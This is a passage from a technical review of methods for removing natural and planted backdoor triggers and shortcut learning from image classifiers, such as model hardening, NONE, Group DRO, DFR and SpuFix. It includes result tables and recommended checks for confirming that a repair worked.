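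Each kind of hardening did much less against the other kind of trigger, so the owner should choose which triggers to harden against based on how someone could alter the inputs. Stickers are the main concern for a camera that reads traffic signs, so patches are the natural choice. A service that accepts uploaded photographs will receive many that people have run through filters, so its model needs hardening against feature changes as well as patches. The table doesn't include a model hardened against both. If the two accuracy losses added up, hardening against both would lower accuracy by about three points.

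The composite result is less worrying than it looks, because people may not keep the original label for the altered pictures either. Training the model on these pictures with their original labels could teach it to ignore half of what they show. An owner should have people label a sample of them before hardening the model with any large trigger.

The same group developed a separate method for faint triggers that cover the whole picture. *DECK* (2022) reports that the method increases class distance for these "pervasive" triggers more than MOTH does. This is further evidence that one round of hardening won't protect against every kind of trigger.

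### Preventing natural backdoors during training

Wang and colleagues try to stop backdoors from forming in the first place. Their method, NONE (short for non-linearity), follows from their view that near-linear neurons create flat regions in which every input gets the target label. They prove that if a trigger with mask *m* and pattern *t* always works and is the model's only trigger, there is exactly one such region:

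mᵢ · xᵢ = mᵢ · tᵢ for every position i

The conditions are a poor fit for natural backdoors, because clean models usually have many triggers and few of them always work.

The neurons in most modern image networks use the function max(0, z), which returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The bend at zero allows the network to learn curved boundaries. A neuron whose input is nearly always positive never reaches the bend, so it acts as a linear function. NONE looks for such neurons while the model is training:

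1. Train on the data as usual and record each neuron's activation for every example.
2. Flag the neurons that stay on the positive side for at least 95% of the examples.
3. Split each flagged neuron's activations into a normal group and the rest. Remove examples whose activations lie too many standard deviations from the normal group's average.
4. Reset the flagged neurons to new starting weights and continue training.

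The study tested natural triggers on four models and averaged over sizes from 2% to 12% of the picture.

| Model | Success rate after ordinary training | Success rate with NONE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 87.62% | 34.21% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 71.88% | 37.49% |
| TrojAI, VGG11 | 72.09% | 56.68% |
| TrojAI, ResNet-18 | 54.33% | 34.98% |

Removal reduced the triggers' average success rate from 71.5% to 40.8%, so they still worked on a large share of pictures. It also lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. In a separate test on nine clean models, the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.02 points on a traffic-sign model to 5.43 points on a model for ten ImageNet classes.

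Step 3 is also risky when the data are clean, because the examples it removes are then merely unusual and could include the few that contradict a shortcut, such as a malignant lesion with a calibration patch beside it. Average accuracy wouldn't reveal this loss. NONE also fails on large planted triggers. It held the attack success rate to 5.18% for a 9-by-9-pixel patch on a 32-by-32 picture, but the rate rose to 32.27% for a 15-by-15 patch and 99.82% for a 20-by-20 one.

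### The price of adversarial training

The strength of adversarial training, ε, is the largest change the algorithm may make to a training picture. Tao and colleagues searched five ImageNet models that other researchers had adversarially trained.

With weak adversarial training, patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time. At ε = 5, the smallest patch that worked was too large to count as a natural backdoor under the study's size limit. But this model classified only 56.13% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 75.80% for a normally trained one, a difference of about 9,800 errors on the 50,000 validation pictures.

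Stronger training didn't always help, either. Triggers that change the picture's features succeeded 20% of the time at ε = 1 and 60% at ε = 3. The training limits the total size of each disturbance, but a patch can change a few pixels completely and a filter can change all of them.

Adversarial training can increase the distance between classes more than hardening with MOTH does, if the owner accepts a larger loss of accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 model, Tao, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training nearly quadrupled the average distance, while MOTH doubled it. Accuracy fell by almost 17 points with adversarial training and just over one point with MOTH. But on a model for photographed house numbers, MOTH gave both larger distances and higher accuracy than adversarial training.

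### Repairs for a shortcut that can be named

An owner who knows what the shortcut is can divide the training data into groups by label and pattern. For chest drains, the four groups are X-rays of collapsed lungs with a drain, collapsed lungs without one, other X-rays with a drain, and other X-rays without one. A model that relies on drains does badly on the second and third. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the groups.

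The most direct repair is to collect more examples of the rare groups, here patients with an untreated collapsed lung and patients whose lung has recovered but who still have a drain. Discarding examples from the common groups also balances the data, but can leave very little of it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs on sets of 800 training images in which the rarest group had eight, so cutting all four groups to eight would leave 32 images.

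#### Weighting the worst group

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the data but minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss over all examples. It does this by giving each group a weight that grows when the group's loss is high. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with *n* examples, where *C* is a constant. With groups of 392 and 8 images, this added term is seven times as large for the smaller group.

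A network can memorise eight pictures and reach a low loss on them while still relying on the shortcut. Group DRO therefore needs strong limits on the weights or early stopping. It also needs a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT) removes the need to label the whole training set. It trains a first model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as likely members of the rare groups, and counts those examples more heavily in a second training run. It still needs some examples with group labels to choose its settings.

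#### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes the network and retrains only its last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the network already represents the real features of the class and just gives the shortcut too much weight.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested when that assumption holds by retraining on edited pictures in which the shortcuts no longer predicted the label. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining everything. For a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four strong shortcuts, retraining the last layer gave only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network. The second network had barely learned what the animals look like, so a new last layer had little to use.

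#### Correcting the model's own counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared several repairs under the hard conditions described above. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender helped develop, was the most consistent. It makes a small change to each picture that changes the model's prediction. A teacher, either a human expert or, in experiments, a model known to be free of the shortcut, then checks whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

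This is much like model hardening, except that the change differs from picture to picture and the teacher checks the label. It also works when a rare group has no examples, because the altered pictures serve as the missing examples. Group DRO and DFR need at least some real examples from that group.

#### Where these methods stand

Alavi also compared repairs on standard test sets. A classifier can use the background to predict the type of bird in Waterbirds, the background and a nearby object to predict the type of car in UrbanCars, and gender to predict blond hair in CelebA. Spawrious links each class to particular locations, and the table shows results for its harder version. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

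| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 34.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 26.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 44.1% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – |
| Edits by an image generator | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 46.5% |

The last two rows show the results of training on edited pictures, such as the same bird with a new background. Exact edits did best, but they are possible only because the makers of Waterbirds and UrbanCars assembled the pictures from separate pieces. With real photographs, an owner would need an image generator to make the edits, and generated edits gave much weaker results. On Waterbirds, UrbanCars and a related set, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

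Group labels are therefore still worth collecting when the owner can get them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* points out that this gets much harder as the number of shortcuts grows. With two classes, going from one pattern to four raises the number of groups from four to 32, many of which may be nearly empty. Even a group with a few examples may not cover the variety of inputs the model will receive in use.

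Edits that accidentally change the object are also dangerous because the image keeps a label that is no longer correct. When Alavi repaired only the background shortcut in a set that also had a watermark shortcut, a 5% rate of such edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The bad edits made the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, so the model relied more on the watermark. Someone should check a sample of the edits by hand before training.

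#### Subtracting a known feature from the score

Neuhaus and colleagues offer a repair for ImageNet models that needs no new labels or training. Their search for spurious features splits a class score into contributions, some of which a person has marked as spurious. SpuFix subtracts those contributions when they are positive:

new score = old score − Σ max(α, 0), over the spurious contributions α

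In the earlier worked example, a picture scored 3 above the class average. One direction contributed 2.8 of that and another contributed 0.2. If the first direction measured bird feeders, SpuFix would subtract 2.8 and leave the picture 0.2 above average. To repair a different network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's features that best tracks the first direction's contribution in the original network across the training pictures.

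SpuFix raised the average AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 in the network used for the search, while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of this drop a good sign, because in some test pictures the object was cropped out and the model had been right only because of the background. The gains in other networks were smaller. AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.859 in a vision transformer, and the largest gain among the stronger models was from 0.882 to 0.907. These results are somewhat biased in SpuFix's favour, since Neuhaus and colleagues chose the Spurious ImageNet photographs using the same contributions that SpuFix removes.

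SpuFix takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but it doesn't remove most of the problem in strong models. It also doesn't change negative contributions. Contributions are measured relative to the class average, so a hummingbird without a feeder can still get a lower score than one with a feeder. An owner worried about missed cases, as with chest drains, would need another repair.

### When a repair exposes another shortcut

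Khani and Liang's lipstick experiment showed that a network can rely more on one spurious feature after losing another. Alavi explains how repairing one shortcut can increase errors even if the model relies on the other shortcuts as much as before. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a strength, and the model is right when the features pointing to the correct label have more combined strength than those pointing away from it.

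Suppose the bird has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2.5. In a picture where only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is positive, so the model is right. Removing the background's influence lowers the total to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong, because the bird and background together had outweighed the watermark but the bird alone does not. The worst case, in which both the background and the watermark are misleading, still improves from −3.5 to −0.5. Repairing both leaves a total of 2 for every picture.

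Alavi found the same pattern with real photographs of birds and backgrounds:

| Shortcut repaired | Only the watermark misleading | Only the background misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The effect was much larger in a test with eight artificial shortcuts. Repairing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. An owner who knows of several shortcuts should therefore try to repair them together. If that isn't possible, it may be best to start with the strongest, based on Alavi's model.

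### Acceptance checks

Accuracy on ordinary test pictures cannot show that a repair worked. Before any repair, Alavi's cat-and-dog network correctly classified 99.2% of ordinary test pictures but none of the pictures in its worst group. The owner should run the checks below on the model before and after the repair, with pictures that the repair did not use.

#### Search again

The repaired model may have a new trigger, so after testing the old one, the owner should repeat the search with new random starts, the same limits, and at least one search tool that the repair did not use. The search should also include other trigger types. In the hardening experiment, an owner who searched only for filters would have concluded that the repair had completely succeeded, although patches still fooled the model 82% of the time.

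Small improvements in class distance can be noise. When Tao, Liu and colleagues measured it 100 times in one model, the average was 57.48 and the standard deviation was 4.56, or about 8% of the average. In their main tests, they therefore searched for each trigger three times and kept the smallest one.

#### Separate the pattern from the label

Next, the owner tests the classifier on inputs in which the pattern and the label disagree, made by adding the pattern to pictures of other classes and removing it from pictures of the target class. For a skin classifier, these would be pictures of malignant lesions with a calibration patch and benign lesions without one. Photographs that contain the pattern but no object from the class, like those in Spurious ImageNet, are a useful addition because they are unedited.

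The owner should then report accuracy for every group, including those in which several patterns are misleading at once. This takes more data than many projects set aside. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within five points takes about 250 images from a group. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the smallest group had two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found that this made choosing between repaired models unreliable.

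#### Look for a replacement shortcut

To see whether the model now relies on something else, the owner can change other suspected patterns one at a time and measure how much the class scores change. This is better than counting changed answers, because when several shortcuts favor the same answer, changing one may not be enough to flip it. In Alavi's test with eight shortcuts, counting changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while measuring the scores found all eight.

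A large edit can also change the scores through its size alone. The owner therefore needs a control edit that is of the same kind but shouldn't affect the scores, such as replacing one forest with another. When Alavi compared suspected shortcuts only with minor pixel changes, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits as shortcuts, but it confirmed none of them with proper controls.

If only the last layer was repaired, the owner should repeat the checks after any further training. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that the rest of the network does not use the spurious feature, and DFR leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This may be harmless while the new last layer is in place, but the shortcut could easily return if someone later fine-tunes the model on data with the old correlation.

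#### What a passed check does not prove

Alavi gives a formula for what such tests can guarantee. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, it is:

error on edited inputs ≤ ordinary error + r / (1 − b)

Here *r* is the share of accepted edits that change the model's answer, and *b* is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that changed the true label. If there are several kinds of edit, the formula uses the largest value of r / (1 − b). For example, if the ordinary error is 2%, *r* is 3% and *b* is 6%, the error on edited inputs is at most about 5.2%. The full formula gives conservative limits. On the bird photographs, they were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured errors were below 2%.

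The guarantee covers only the kinds of edit in the test, applied one at a time. It also assumes that the edits the checker accepts are typical, so it can fail if the checker tends to reject edits that would have made the model misclassify the picture.

A new trigger search has similar limits, since it can miss triggers of a form it does not try. After years of contests, Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of planted backdoors an unsolved problem and warn that some vulnerabilities may remain after a repair. An owner can report that a particular search, with stated limits and number of restarts, found no trigger in the repaired model, but this does not establish that the model has none.
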